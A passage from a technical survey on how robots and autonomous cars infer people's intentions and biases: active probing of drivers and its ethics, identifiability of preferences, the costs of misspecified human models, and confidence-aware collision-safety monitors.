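In a group, the robot also has to choose whom to learn about. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) simulated a robot moving among up to 100 people, each with a personality described by three numbers. The robot adds up the expected information gain for everyone it can see. This draws it towards strangers, because it has little left to learn about people it already knows. Planning took 0.08 seconds per step with one person and 0.46 seconds with 30.

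On average, the active robot's estimates had 29.2% less error and 79.9% less entropy than those of a passive robot, which was the same but without the information term. The advantage was greatest when there were few people. In a ring-shaped corridor with one person, the average error was 1.67 for the active robot and 3.46 for the passive one. With 100 people, the errors were 1.85 and 2.13 respectively. The gap was smaller because people in a crowd constantly react to one another, so the robot only has to watch. A robot car in busy traffic could likewise learn something from how a driver treats other cars before it tests that driver.

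In another part of the study, 20 people watched videos of the simulation and judged whether highlighted figures were aggressive or shy. They were right 81.5% of the time when the active robot was in the scene and 63.9% of the time when the passive one was. They did not use the robot's human model, so the result suggests that probing made the figures' behaviour itself more revealing.

The robot did less well with human players. The same 20 people each steered a figure through a crowd, and the robot sorted them into two personality types. Its classification matched a standard questionnaire for 70% of them, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common type. The robot also depended on its model of how people move. When Ji and colleagues changed how the simulated people moved without updating that model, the robot could still separate three personality types, but it mistook normal people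 for aggressive ones.

### Testing people who have not agreed to it

Probing puts people at some risk to gain information, and the driver in the next lane has not agreed to take part. When a robot car nudges towards other drivers to test their attention, it identifies the distracted ones by their failure to respond, so the people in most danger are the least able to protect themselves. In one manoeuvre in the 2016 study, the robot car braked in front of someone playing a game on a phone, which was harmless only because it happened in a simulator. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people would accept being probed, and they call safe exploration crucial.

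One reply is that human drivers do the same thing. Sadigh and colleagues begin with a driver who nudges towards the next lane to see whether anyone will make room. But that driver shares the danger, while an empty robot car has nobody inside to be hurt. A company could also have thousands of cars making the same nudge every day.

Another reason for probing is that avoiding interaction has drawbacks too. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* argues that cars which only try to stay out of people's way are physically safe but end up defensive and opaque. This is a good reason for a robot car to take drivers' reactions into account, but a weaker one for provoking reactions in order to learn from them. In Tian and colleagues' simulations, the passive planner merged with a similar success rate and only took longer. The extra probing mainly saved time, mostly for the robot car.

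A stronger defence is that probing can protect the driver later, as when the car in the 2016 study moved back into its lane after detecting distraction. This works only if the first nudge is safe. A chance constraint does not ensure that, because it averages the risk over the robot's belief about the driver. If the robot car puts the probability of distraction at 0.5%, the constraint allows a move that would certainly hit a distracted driver. A stricter rule would allow only probes that are safe for every kind of driver on the robot's list. The car could then drift to the edge of its own lane but not cross the line in front of someone. It would learn less from each probe, and the rule would still not protect a driver whose behaviour is not on the list.

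Evidence on how people feel about probing is scarce. After Ji and colleagues' game, 16 of the 20 players said no other figure had behaved unacceptably. The players had not been told that a robot might be present, but they had agreed to take part in a study, nobody could get hurt, and the researchers had made the robot interact less readily.

How much probing a person undergoes also matters. In the ring-shaped corridor with one simulated person, the active robot had 2,029 close encounters and the passive robot had 82. For a later game with seven autistic and eight neurotypical young people, the researchers made the weight on information fall quickly while the robot was near the player and recover slowly after it moved away. A similar rule could stop a robot car from repeatedly testing the same driver, but it wouldn't stop several robot cars from each testing that driver during one journey.

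Probing can also change the person it is meant to measure. Sadigh and colleagues note that a defensive driver may become more aggressive when probed. Probing can make a driver more cooperative too. In an example from *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), the robot's belief about a driver shifts towards aggressive during the probe, then to neutral, and finally to cooperative when the driver yields. According to the paper, the probing also influenced the driver's intention to yield, so the robot may have produced some of the cooperation it inferred.

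*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) raises the same problem for a car and its own driver. A car that asks its driver questions and adapts to the answers helps shape the behaviour it observes. Tian and colleagues' planner holds the human driver's latent state fixed during a merge, so it can't represent changes to that state caused by its own actions. If a patient driver closed the gap out of annoyance at being nudged, the planner would infer that the driver had been aggressive from the start.

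## Whether errors can be told apart from aims, and what a wrong model costs

When a driver speeds up beside a merging robot car, the robot car can measure the movement but not the reason for it. The driver may want to keep the robot car out, or may want to let it in and have misjudged the gap. The models described so far rely on assumptions to decide between such explanations. Noisy rationality, for example, assumes that the action a person takes most often in a situation is the one they value most. There is a strong argument that watching people, for however long, can never replace such an assumption.

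### Why more observation does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, begin by splitting behaviour into two parts. A reward function R describes what the person wants. A *planner* p turns that reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's skills, habits and biases. If π is the person's policy, meaning the action they take in every situation, then

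p(R) = π

The robot can observe π but not p or R. To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot knows π perfectly. It can predict everything the person will do, so it would learn nothing from further observation.

Many pairs of a planner p and a reward function R produce the same behaviour π. Every reward function fits, because some planner always ignores the reward and produces π anyway. The driver who does not slow may want to stay ahead and be succeeding, may want to let the robot car in but be bad at it, or may want nothing and hold their speed out of habit. If the robot tries to act on the person's behalf, its shortfall will be at least half the largest possible under some compatible reward function.

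When several explanations fit equally well, the usual approach is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π. Some absurd pairs are almost that simple. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner always outputs π. In another, the person's only wish in each situation is to do what they do.

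Preferring simpler explanations also can't rule out that a person's goals are the opposite of what they seem. If we flip the sign of every reward and assume that the person always plans to get the *lowest* total, the predicted behaviour stays the same and the description is barely longer. A driver who has avoided collisions for 20 years could have been trying to crash and failing every time. In the earlier example, a driver who values yielding at 2 and continuing at 1 yields 73% of the time at β = 1. A driver with values of −2 and −1 and a β of −1 also yields 73% of the time. Roboticists exclude the second driver by requiring that β not be negative, which assumes that people generally act for their goals. Recordings of traffic can't establish that assumption.

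The last step, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but do not prove, is that the true pair is more complicated than the absurd ones. A true account of human bias would need a lot of detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what each person will pay for chocolate or for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and change their minds when someone rewords the question, so π alone doesn't seem to determine the account.

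This step is the weakest, because nobody can yet formally define a "reasonable" pair. But even if the step fails, the true pair and its reversal are still about equally simple. The argument also depends on the programming language, because the true pair could have the shortest program in a strange enough language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take short programs.

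They conclude that a robot needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share some normative assumptions.

The problem is less serious for a merge than it sounds, because all the compatible pairs predict the same behaviour. A robot car that knew π could avoid a collision without separating aims from errors. But real robots know only a small part of π and use p and R to predict the rest, so the distinction can still matter. A driver who misjudged the gap may brake at the sound of a horn, while one who wants to stay ahead may not. The problem is worst for a robot meant to give people what they want, such as a car choosing a driving style for its passenger.

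### Learning a person's biases from several tasks

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept the argument and look for the weakest assumptions that get around it. In their example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A robot that attributed this to a preference for immediate pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

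Their method assumes that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, so a bias seen in one task helps to interpret the others. This doesn't rule out the reversed pair, because someone could also try to get the lowest reward in every task. The researchers therefore also assume either that the robot knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

The researchers tested the method on simulated human demonstrators moving around 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. The 12 kinds of demonstrator included short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, each with and without random errors. A neural network learned how the demonstrator planned, and the robot then used it to infer the rewards. The researchers scored the inferred rewards by how much true reward the robot earned when it planned with them. They also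 moved the walls and checked how well each model predicted the demonstrator's actions in the new grids.

| How the robot models the person's planning | Share of possible reward earned, average over all demonstrators | Actions predicted correctly, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes it is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumes it is noisily rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learns it, knowing the aims in some tasks | 89.5% | 62.0% |
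| Learns it, starting from near-optimal planning | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learns it with neither assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The model with neither assumption best predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless, much as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. A designer who judged human models only by how well they predict behaviour would have chosen this model.

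Learning the biases introduced error, because the neural network only approximates planning. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour earned 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases, but their results support this only for demonstrators who made no random errors. With noisily rational demonstrators, the exact planner earned 8.7%. Its average over all 12 kinds of demonstrator was 71.9%, well below both learning methods that used an extra assumption.

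The experiment used 8,000 demonstrations and no real people. A robot car sees one short demonstration from each driver during a merge, so it would have to learn common biases from other drivers beforehand and assume each new driver shares them.

### When a wrong model is worse than no inference

Chan and colleagues measured how much a robot loses by assuming the wrong bias. They started from the *Bellman equation*, the same kind of calculation that gives level-k drivers their values:

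V(s) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

Here P is the probability that action a leads from situation s to situation s′. Each bias changes one part of the equation.

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | An average weighted towards better actions | Random error |
| Probabilities P | Likely outcomes seem nearly certain | Illusion of control |
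| Probabilities P | Good outcomes seem more likely, or less | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward r | Large amounts shrink, and losses get their own weight | Distorted gains and losses |
| Adding r to the future value | Comparing the two instead | Caring only about the best moment |
| Discounting | A lower γ, or only a few steps ahead | Short-sightedness |

The researchers generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. A simulated person with one of these biases acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and the robot used Bayes' rule to infer which of 64 possible reward functions the person had.

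The robot's score was its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. A robot that learns nothing and treats all 64 reward functions as equally likely scores 4.16. A confidently wrong robot that gives the true one a probability of one in a thousand does worse, scoring 6.9.

Robots that assumed noisy rationality made such mistakes. When the person had a different bias, the robots' inferences could be worse than their initial beliefs. Assuming the wrong model did far more damage than the biases themselves, both in the random problems and in a driving simulation. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because they didn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that they hardly care about the larger reward. Similarly, a robot car could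 conclude that a driver who looks only one second ahead doesn't mind collisions.

A robot with the correct model of a person's bias could learn more from that person than from a rational one. Chan and colleagues found this for at least one strength of every bias except the distortion of gains and losses. A biased person's behaviour may vary with differences in preference that often leave a rational person's behaviour unchanged.

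Random errors can help a robot infer how strongly a driver prefers to yield. A perfectly rational driver always yields, whether yielding is worth one point more than continuing or two points more. At β = 1, a noisily rational driver yields 73% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so a robot that saw enough choices could tell the two cases apart.

The same thing happened in a simulated merge with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four, so the robot learned almost nothing. Its log loss was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead merged under some reward functions, but went off the road to overtake the car in front if they cared enough about speed. With these drivers, the robot's log loss fell to 0.690, meaning the probability it gave to the true reward function rose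 from about 25% to about 50%.

The model does not have to be exact. In many cases, a robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. This is encouraging for designers, who are more likely to know that drivers don't look far enough ahead than to know how far they look. But the robot in these tests could compute its beliefs exactly, and the people were all simulated with one bias at a time, whereas a real driver may be both short-sighted and overconfident.

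### How much a small error can matter

A robot can badly misjudge a person's aims even when its model of human behavior is nearly correct. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any problem with continuous actions, any human model and any set of observations, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

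In their example, actions are numbers from 0 to 1, and a parameter θ determines which end of the range the person prefers. The true θ is near 0, so the person generally prefers low numbers. But they also have an enormously exaggerated liking for an interval around 1, which is so narrow that they rarely choose anything in it. The model's overall error is therefore tiny. If the one action the robot sees falls in that interval, the robot infers that θ is about 1.

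A comparable driver would usually brake gently but be oddly drawn to one exact pedal position, and the robot car would have to observe that position. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with the observed data, so they look for conditions that rule them out.

The condition they use is *strong log-concavity*. Take one action in one situation, and plot the logarithm of its probability against θ. The curve must form a single hill, bending downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. If an action becomes less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again at a still higher θ. When this holds for both the person and the robot's model, the expected squared error has a limit:

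E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2 / c) · D

Here θ̃ is the robot's estimate and θ* is the true value. D is the model error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted action probabilities, averaged over the situations the person meets. Halving the model error halves the limit on the estimate's squared error.

The guarantee is weak when c is small, as it can be for very predictable people. Suppose a noisily rational driver chooses between yielding and continuing, and θ is the difference in value between the two. The curve then bends by β² · p · (1 − p), where p is the chance of yielding. At β = 1, this is about 0.20 for a driver who yields 73% of the time, but only 0.01 for one who yields 99% of the time. If the robot car has to allow for both drivers, c can be at most 0.01. Even a model error of 0.01 then allows a squared error of up to 2, or an error in θ of about 1.4, which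 is larger than the true θ of 1 for the driver who yields 73% of the time.

Ordinary behaviour can also break the condition. Hong and colleagues give a small grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Similarly, a driver in no hurry may slow to let the robot car in, while one in a moderate hurry may keep their speed. A driver in a great hurry may also slow, to move behind the robot car into a faster lane.

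Their test on human data used *Lunar Lander*, with the position of the landing pad as the unknown aim. Ten people played, and the researchers trained a network to copy their pooled play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The robot first assumed near-optimal play, and the researchers gradually mixed the copied play into its model. As the model came closer to the copy, the robot inferred the pad's position more accurately, and small errors in the model never produced very large errors in the inferred position. The researchers saw the same pattern with simulated players who were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning.

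These results suggest that better human models usually bring better inferences, though the human test was favourable. The "true" player was the network rather than any of the ten people, and the robot had to infer only one number. Mixing in more of the copy also guaranteed that the model moved towards the right answer, whereas someone improving a model of real drivers doesn't know which changes would do that.

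### Errors in β, foresight and physics

Some parts of a human model matter much more than others. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which modeling errors are tolerable when the robot has unlimited data. They count an error as tolerable if the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one.

By this standard, noisy rationality works for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often, even if their other choices don't follow the exponential formula. It doesn't work for the distracted driver from the worked update, who keeps their speed 90% of the time when slowing would be better. A model that assumes perfect rationality works only for people who never make errors, so noisy rationality has an advantage over the early equilibrium planners.

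A stricter standard requires the inferred reward function to rank every policy correctly, including the bad ones. A robot that assumes noisy rationality can meet this standard only if any error in its model of the person is limited to β. A wrong β changes the scale of the inferred rewards but not how they rank the policies. With little data, or a fixed list of possible reward functions, a wrong β can still make the robot too confident.

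Neither standard allows a wrong discount factor or a wrong idea of what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function, though in 2022 they had expected that it would. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. However small the error in the discount factor or in the idea of what actions lead to, the inferred and true versions of some reward functions end up about 0.5 apart. Small changes in the person's policy can push the distance close to 1.

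This happens because very different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Suppose we add γ · Φ to the driver's reward for arriving in a situation and subtract Φ when they leave it one step later. After discounting by γ, the two terms cancel exactly, so the driver acts as before however large Φ is, and the robot can't tell from the behaviour whether the reward function includes them. If the driver's discount factor is really 0.95 and the robot assumes 0.96, the terms no longer cancel. With Φ at 1,000, about 10 points are left over, as much as the penalty for a collision in the merging game.

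Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful result for the same kind of error. They show that the model error grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor, though the multiplier can be very large. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.96, two actions and rewards of up to 10 points, their formula guarantees only that the model error is at most 200, which rules out almost nothing. The errors in their experiments were far below such limits.

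Skalse and Abate also object to measuring the difference between reward functions by squared distance. If every reward is tiny, a reward function and its opposite are very close by this measure, although one leads to the best behaviour and the other to the worst. They add that log-concavity is hard to interpret, and that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

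The disagreement is mostly about what designers should worry about. Skalse and Abate show that no guarantee covers every possible reward function. Hong and colleagues study what tends to happen with a few parameters and natural biases. A robot car that scores drivers on a few features, such as speed and spacing, leaves little room for large rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, but only if the restricted set still includes the true one.

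### Options the person did not have

A robot can also be wrong about what the person could have done instead. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they haven't noticed a cheaper and larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and higher prices.

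A driver in a merge might hold their speed because a lorry is following too closely for them to brake. Their steady speed is then no evidence of whether they are polite or assertive. A robot car that doesn't account for the lorry may give polite drivers a 27% chance of holding their speed and assertive ones a 73% chance. It will then multiply the odds that the driver is assertive rather than polite by 2.7.

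Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing paths through grids with patches of lava, while a robot assumed they had a different set of paths to choose from. They tested 24 cases for each kind of mismatch and measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot given the person's real options.

Half or more of the mismatches did no harm because they didn't change the robot's best plan. When the best path was available to the person and was on the robot's list of paths the person could take, the average regret was 0.04 if the robot listed too few paths and −0.04 if it listed too many, which means that listing too many helped slightly. The average regret was 0.23 when the best path wasn't available to the person but the robot listed it along with everything the person could do.

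Regret was highest when the person lacked the best path and each list also contained paths missing from the other, averaging 2.06 and reaching 24.7 in the worst case. The least bad path open to the person can then be the worst one on the robot's list, so the robot concludes that the person wanted the opposite of what they actually wanted. For example, the driver in front of the lorry may only be able to hold their speed, or brake hard and be hit from behind. If the robot car's list contains holding speed, easing off and changing lanes, the driver appears, by holding their speed, to have chosen the most dangerous of the three on purpose.

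Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options. This makes the worst mismatch less likely, but near-duplicate options distort the predicted probabilities in the standard noisy-rationality formula. The simulations also mostly used randomly chosen options, whereas real drivers tend to overlook the same things, such as a gap behind them.

### Acting with a partner who is not optimal

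A wrong inference does harm only when the robot acts on it. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied this in a simplified version of *Overcooked* in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They trained some agents with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents, and these agents learned to expect a partner who plays as they do. The researchers also recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, split the recordings into two groups, and used one group to build a model that copied human play. They then trained another agent with that model as its partner.

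Training an agent against copies of itself works well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake only helps, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. In one small example, an agent chooses a branch that earns 8 points if its partner plays well and 1 if the partner doesn't. Merging in traffic is similar in one respect, because a driver who fails to brake when they should leaves both sides worse off.

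The agents trained with themselves did very well together, but much worse with a second model of human play, which the researchers built from the other group of recordings. The agent trained with the human model did far better with that second model. In a study with 60 people, it scored significantly higher overall than either of the other kinds of agent. It did better in three of the five kitchens and about the same in the other two.

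The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned how the stubborn agents behaved and worked around them. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained with copies of themselves usually expected everyone to move in one direction. When a person went the other way, the agent kept bumping into them until they gave up. A team can therefore score well even if the agent has a bad model of the person, as long as the person adapts. On a road, that would mean relying on other drivers to avoid the robot car.

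Using a human model did not always help. A planner that knew exactly how its simulated partner would act did better than one that expected optimal play. But when the planner used one of two models of human play and its partner followed the other, the planner got stuck in loops and could do much worse. The human models were deterministic to save computation, so the planner treated each prediction as certain and did not plan for other responses. A robot car with a detailed but overconfident model of drivers could fail in a similar way.

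The copied human play was more random than the other training partners, so the agent may have benefited from meeting more varied situations rather than from learning about people. Carroll and colleagues doubt this, because training with a population should also add variety and did not solve the problem. Each person also played with only one kind of agent, so differences in skill between players make the comparison less precise. *CooT* (2025) avoids this by having each participant play with seven agents in each of three kitchens.

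Later work supports the idea that variety matters, at least when it covers different ways of cooperating. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions scored significantly above the average for playing with an expert human, though the evidence was modest (p = 0.045).

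But partners who cooperate in different ways may all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with varied partners who all aimed to make the highest-scoring soup, which was made from onions. When a person tried to make tomato soup, the agent kept adding onions and produced worthless mixtures. It had never trained with a partner who preferred tomatoes, so it treated the preference like a mistake. The paper proposes training the agent with partners who have a wider range of preferences, including ones that lower the score, but the designers still have to think of those preferences in advance.

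## Noticing that the model is wrong

The agent that kept adding onions to a tomato soup had no way to notice that its model of the cook was wrong. A robot car could avoid this problem by not modelling another driver at all and instead guarding against everything that driver could physically do. Suppose the driver is travelling at 12 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at 3. They could be anywhere from 9 to 30 metres further along the lane after two seconds, and from 9 to 72 metres after four. A robot car that stays out of that whole stretch will rarely find a gap in traffic.

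Roboticists call this the *frozen robot problem*. A robot can also freeze when its model of people leaves out how they react to it, like the cars Dragan described that never manage to merge. Modeling those reactions lets the car merge, but if its plan depends on another driver braking and that driver is looking at a phone, the two cars may crash.

### Working backwards from a collision

The 63-metre stretch is so long partly because the calculation ignores what the robot car could do to escape. *Backward reachability* takes escape into account. It starts with every situation in which the two cars overlap, then finds every situation from which the driver could force an overlap one moment later, whatever the robot car did. Repeating this step to cover a longer period, such as two seconds, gives the *backward reachable tube*. Outside the tube, the robot car always has some way to avoid a collision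 during that period.

This is a zero-sum game, in which the driver gains exactly what the robot car loses. In discrete steps, its value is

V_{k+1}(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u min_h V_k(f(x, u, h)) }, starting from V_0(x) = ℓ(x)

Here ℓ(x) is the gap between the cars in situation x, and the gap is zero or negative if they overlap. The function f gives the next situation after the robot's action u and the driver's action h. V_k(x) is the smallest gap over the next k steps if the robot car tries to keep the gap wide and the driver tries to close it. The tube contains every situation in which V is zero or less. In their paper on safety monitors, Tian and colleagues solve a continuous-time version with five variables: the cars' relative position (two numbers), their relative heading and their two speeds.

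Suppose the robot car has just entered the lane at 10 metres per second, ahead of a driver doing 12, and can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. If the driver accelerates at 3, the gap shrinks by 6 metres in two seconds, so every gap of 6 metres or less is in the tube. If the driver doesn't accelerate, the gap shrinks by only 1 metre before the robot car starts to pull away. Most of the tube therefore protects against a driver who speeds up towards the car in front.

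A *safety monitor* lets the planner drive until the cars reach the edge of the tube, then takes over with the action that works best against the worst-case driver. It works with any planner and requires no assumptions about the driver's state of mind. Its guarantee holds only if the measurements are accurate and the limits on how hard each car can brake, accelerate and steer are correct. In *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bajcsy (2022) considers it too pessimistic to model the person as an adversary seeking a collision in many encounters between people and robots.

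### Turning β into a measure of confidence

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, keep the human model but have the robot rely on it only as much as its recent accuracy justifies. They treat a low β as a sign that the model is poor, not that the person is careless. The robot updates a belief over about ten values of β each time the person acts.

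In the driver example, yielding has a value of 2 and continuing has a value of 1. The driver continues 5% of the time if β = 3 and 50% of the time if β = 0. A robot car that starts with equal belief in both predicts a 27% chance that the driver will continue. If the driver does continue, the car's belief in β = 0 rises from 50% to 91%, and its predicted chance of continuing at the next such choice rises to 46%. For a pedestrian, the action is a direction of movement, so a lower β spreads the predictions from a narrow band ahead of the person to a wide area around them.

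Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in simulations of a small quadcopter crossing the same room. The quadcopter rejected any point on a path with more than a 1% computed chance of collision. One version of the robot inferred β, a second fixed it at 10 and so was always confident, and a third fixed it at 0.05 and so was never confident. When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three versions did about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill the robot didn't know about, the version that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and also arrived sooner than the other two. When people walked to a goal the robot didn't know about, all three kept similar distances, but the version that inferred β arrived several seconds sooner. The recorded people could not react to the quadcopter, so these tests don't show how the robot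 would affect a person's movements.

The never-confident quadcopter also came closer to people near the spill, although its predictions were the widest. One possible reason is that the 1% limit applies to each place separately, so wider predictions make this kind of robot more careful only up to a point. If the robot spread its prediction evenly over the 3.66-metre-square floor, the chance of finding the person in any 30-centimetre square would be 0.7%. A quadcopter with no idea where the person was could therefore fly anywhere, if it added no margin for its own tracking errors.

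Fisac and colleagues also estimate the risk of a whole path from its riskiest moment. Eight moments with a 0.9% risk each would pass the 1% limit, though the total risk could be as high as 7.2%. They acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it. In *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) therefore describe the paths as collision-free with high probability only "to a good approximation". In demonstrations of this work that Bajcsy presents, fixing β at 20 led a quadcopter to collide with a pedestrian, while a quadcopter that inferred β avoided a pedestrian who turned unexpectedly.

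The same measure can tell a robot when not to learn. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. The robot compares each push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the things it knows about, such as the cup's height above the table:

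β = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is how much the person wants to save effort. Pushing the arm straight down is an efficient way to lower the cup, so β is high. If the person is trying to turn the cup upright and the robot's model doesn't include the cup's angle, the push looks like a clumsy attempt to change the height, so β is low and the robot barely changes its estimate of what the person wants.

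Twelve people tested this method against one with a fixed β. The two methods performed about the same when participants corrected something the robot's model included. When the model didn't include it, the arm's behaviour was significantly closer to the target with the inferred β, and participants reported fewer unwanted changes. The robot still didn't learn what they were trying to teach it, but it disrupted less of what was already correct.

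### A monitor that relaxes when drivers cooperate

Tian and colleagues combine this use of β with backward reachability. Their monitor keeps the zero-sum game but limits the driver to actions that are plausible under a model of human driving, a noisy leader-follower game. The robot car maintains a joint belief over the driver's role (leader or follower) and the value of β (0.1, 1 or 20). It samples driver trajectories and discards any whose probability is 0.001 or less. It then finds the extremes of acceleration and steering in the remaining trajectories and looks up a tube computed in advance for those limits.

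If the driver is cooperating, they make room in most of the remaining trajectories, so the tube shrinks, as in the earlier example where the driver couldn't accelerate. If the driver does something improbable for both a leader and a follower, β falls. All the trajectories then become about equally likely, and the monitor goes back to the full tube.

The researchers tested the monitor in a simulated roundabout and on a simulated highway, with 20 interactions per test. The table shows the percentage of time steps in which the monitor overrode the planner.

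| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full tube | Roundabout, confidence-aware | Highway, full tube | Highway, confidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows the model with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

When the driver followed the model, the robot's reward in the roundabout was 28% higher than with the full tube. None of these tests had a collision, but 20 encounters without a crash are consistent with a crash rate of up to about 14%.

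Tian and colleagues then removed parts of the monitor to see what each contributed. Without β, the robot car inferred only whether the driver was leading or following, and it collided in 25% of roundabout encounters with the distracted driver. The monitor intervened in only 11.3% of time steps because it kept relying on a model that didn't apply. Another version kept β but used a model of a driver who ignores the robot. It had no collisions, but it didn't anticipate a cooperative driver's reactions and overrode the planner in 24.7% of time steps, about as often as with the full tube. Measuring confidence makes the monitor less cautious only if the underlying model describes how people respond to the robot.

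The worst-case guarantee also no longer holds with the smaller tube. In the earlier example, if the driver has been cooperating and the monitor assumes they won't accelerate, it would accept a gap of 4 metres. If the driver then accelerated at 3 metres per second squared, they would hit the robot car about 1.5 seconds later, even if it sped up as hard as it could.

The researchers also replayed 200 recorded interactions between real cars, treating one car in each pair as the robot. The confidence-aware tube was significantly smaller than the full one and flagged fewer interactions as unsafe. They compared both with a third tube, calculated in hindsight from the most extreme acceleration and steering the other driver used. Even that tube was more cautious than real drivers, who sometimes entered it. Recorded cars can't respond to a monitor, so the replay suggests how often one would interfere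 with ordinary driving, but not how many crashes it would prevent.

### Whether the warning comes in time

β falls only after a person has done something surprising, and the robot then needs enough time to react. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a robot car approaching a junction at 21 metres per second when another car runs a stop sign. The robot's neural-network predictor expects that car to stay put, because the cars around it do. When it starts to move, the robot immediately loses confidence in the prediction and detects a possible collision 47.8 metres before the stop line. Stopping by the line would take a deceleration of 4.6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking but possible. Without the confidence measure, the robot detects the danger only 5.83 metres before the line and crashes. Stopping in that distance would take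 about 38 metres per second squared, several times what a car's brakes can manage.

The robot car had time to brake because the other car moved early. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculate how quickly a robot could learn something about a person in the best and worst cases. They model how each human action changes the robot's estimate, then find the actions that would bring it to the right answer soonest and latest. In an indoor example in Bajcsy's thesis, the shortest time a robot would need to learn that its model didn't cover a pedestrian ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the pedestrian was. A car at 12 metres per second travels 11 to 33 metres in that time, and the robot would need longer if the person's behaviour were less revealing.

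Such calculations can help with plans that branch once the robot knows a person's intent, like those of Peters and colleagues. In another example in the thesis, a plan that branched too early led to a collision, while one that allowed for the longest learning time was safe.

A wrong model can also fit well until the critical moment. Attentive and distracted drivers behave alike before a merge, so each uneventful second raises β without showing how the driver will react.

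Bobu and colleagues found a similar problem with their robot arm. They asked 12 people to guide it while keeping a cup of coffee away from their own bodies, a goal the robot's model didn't include. From one starting position, the robot's confidence was appropriately low. From another, some people's paths also happened to avoid a laptop, which the model did include, and the robot became highly confident that those people were protecting the laptop. The researchers consider this perhaps the method's biggest limitation and expect it to be worse in more flexible models, which can explain almost any single action.

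### What a low β leaves open

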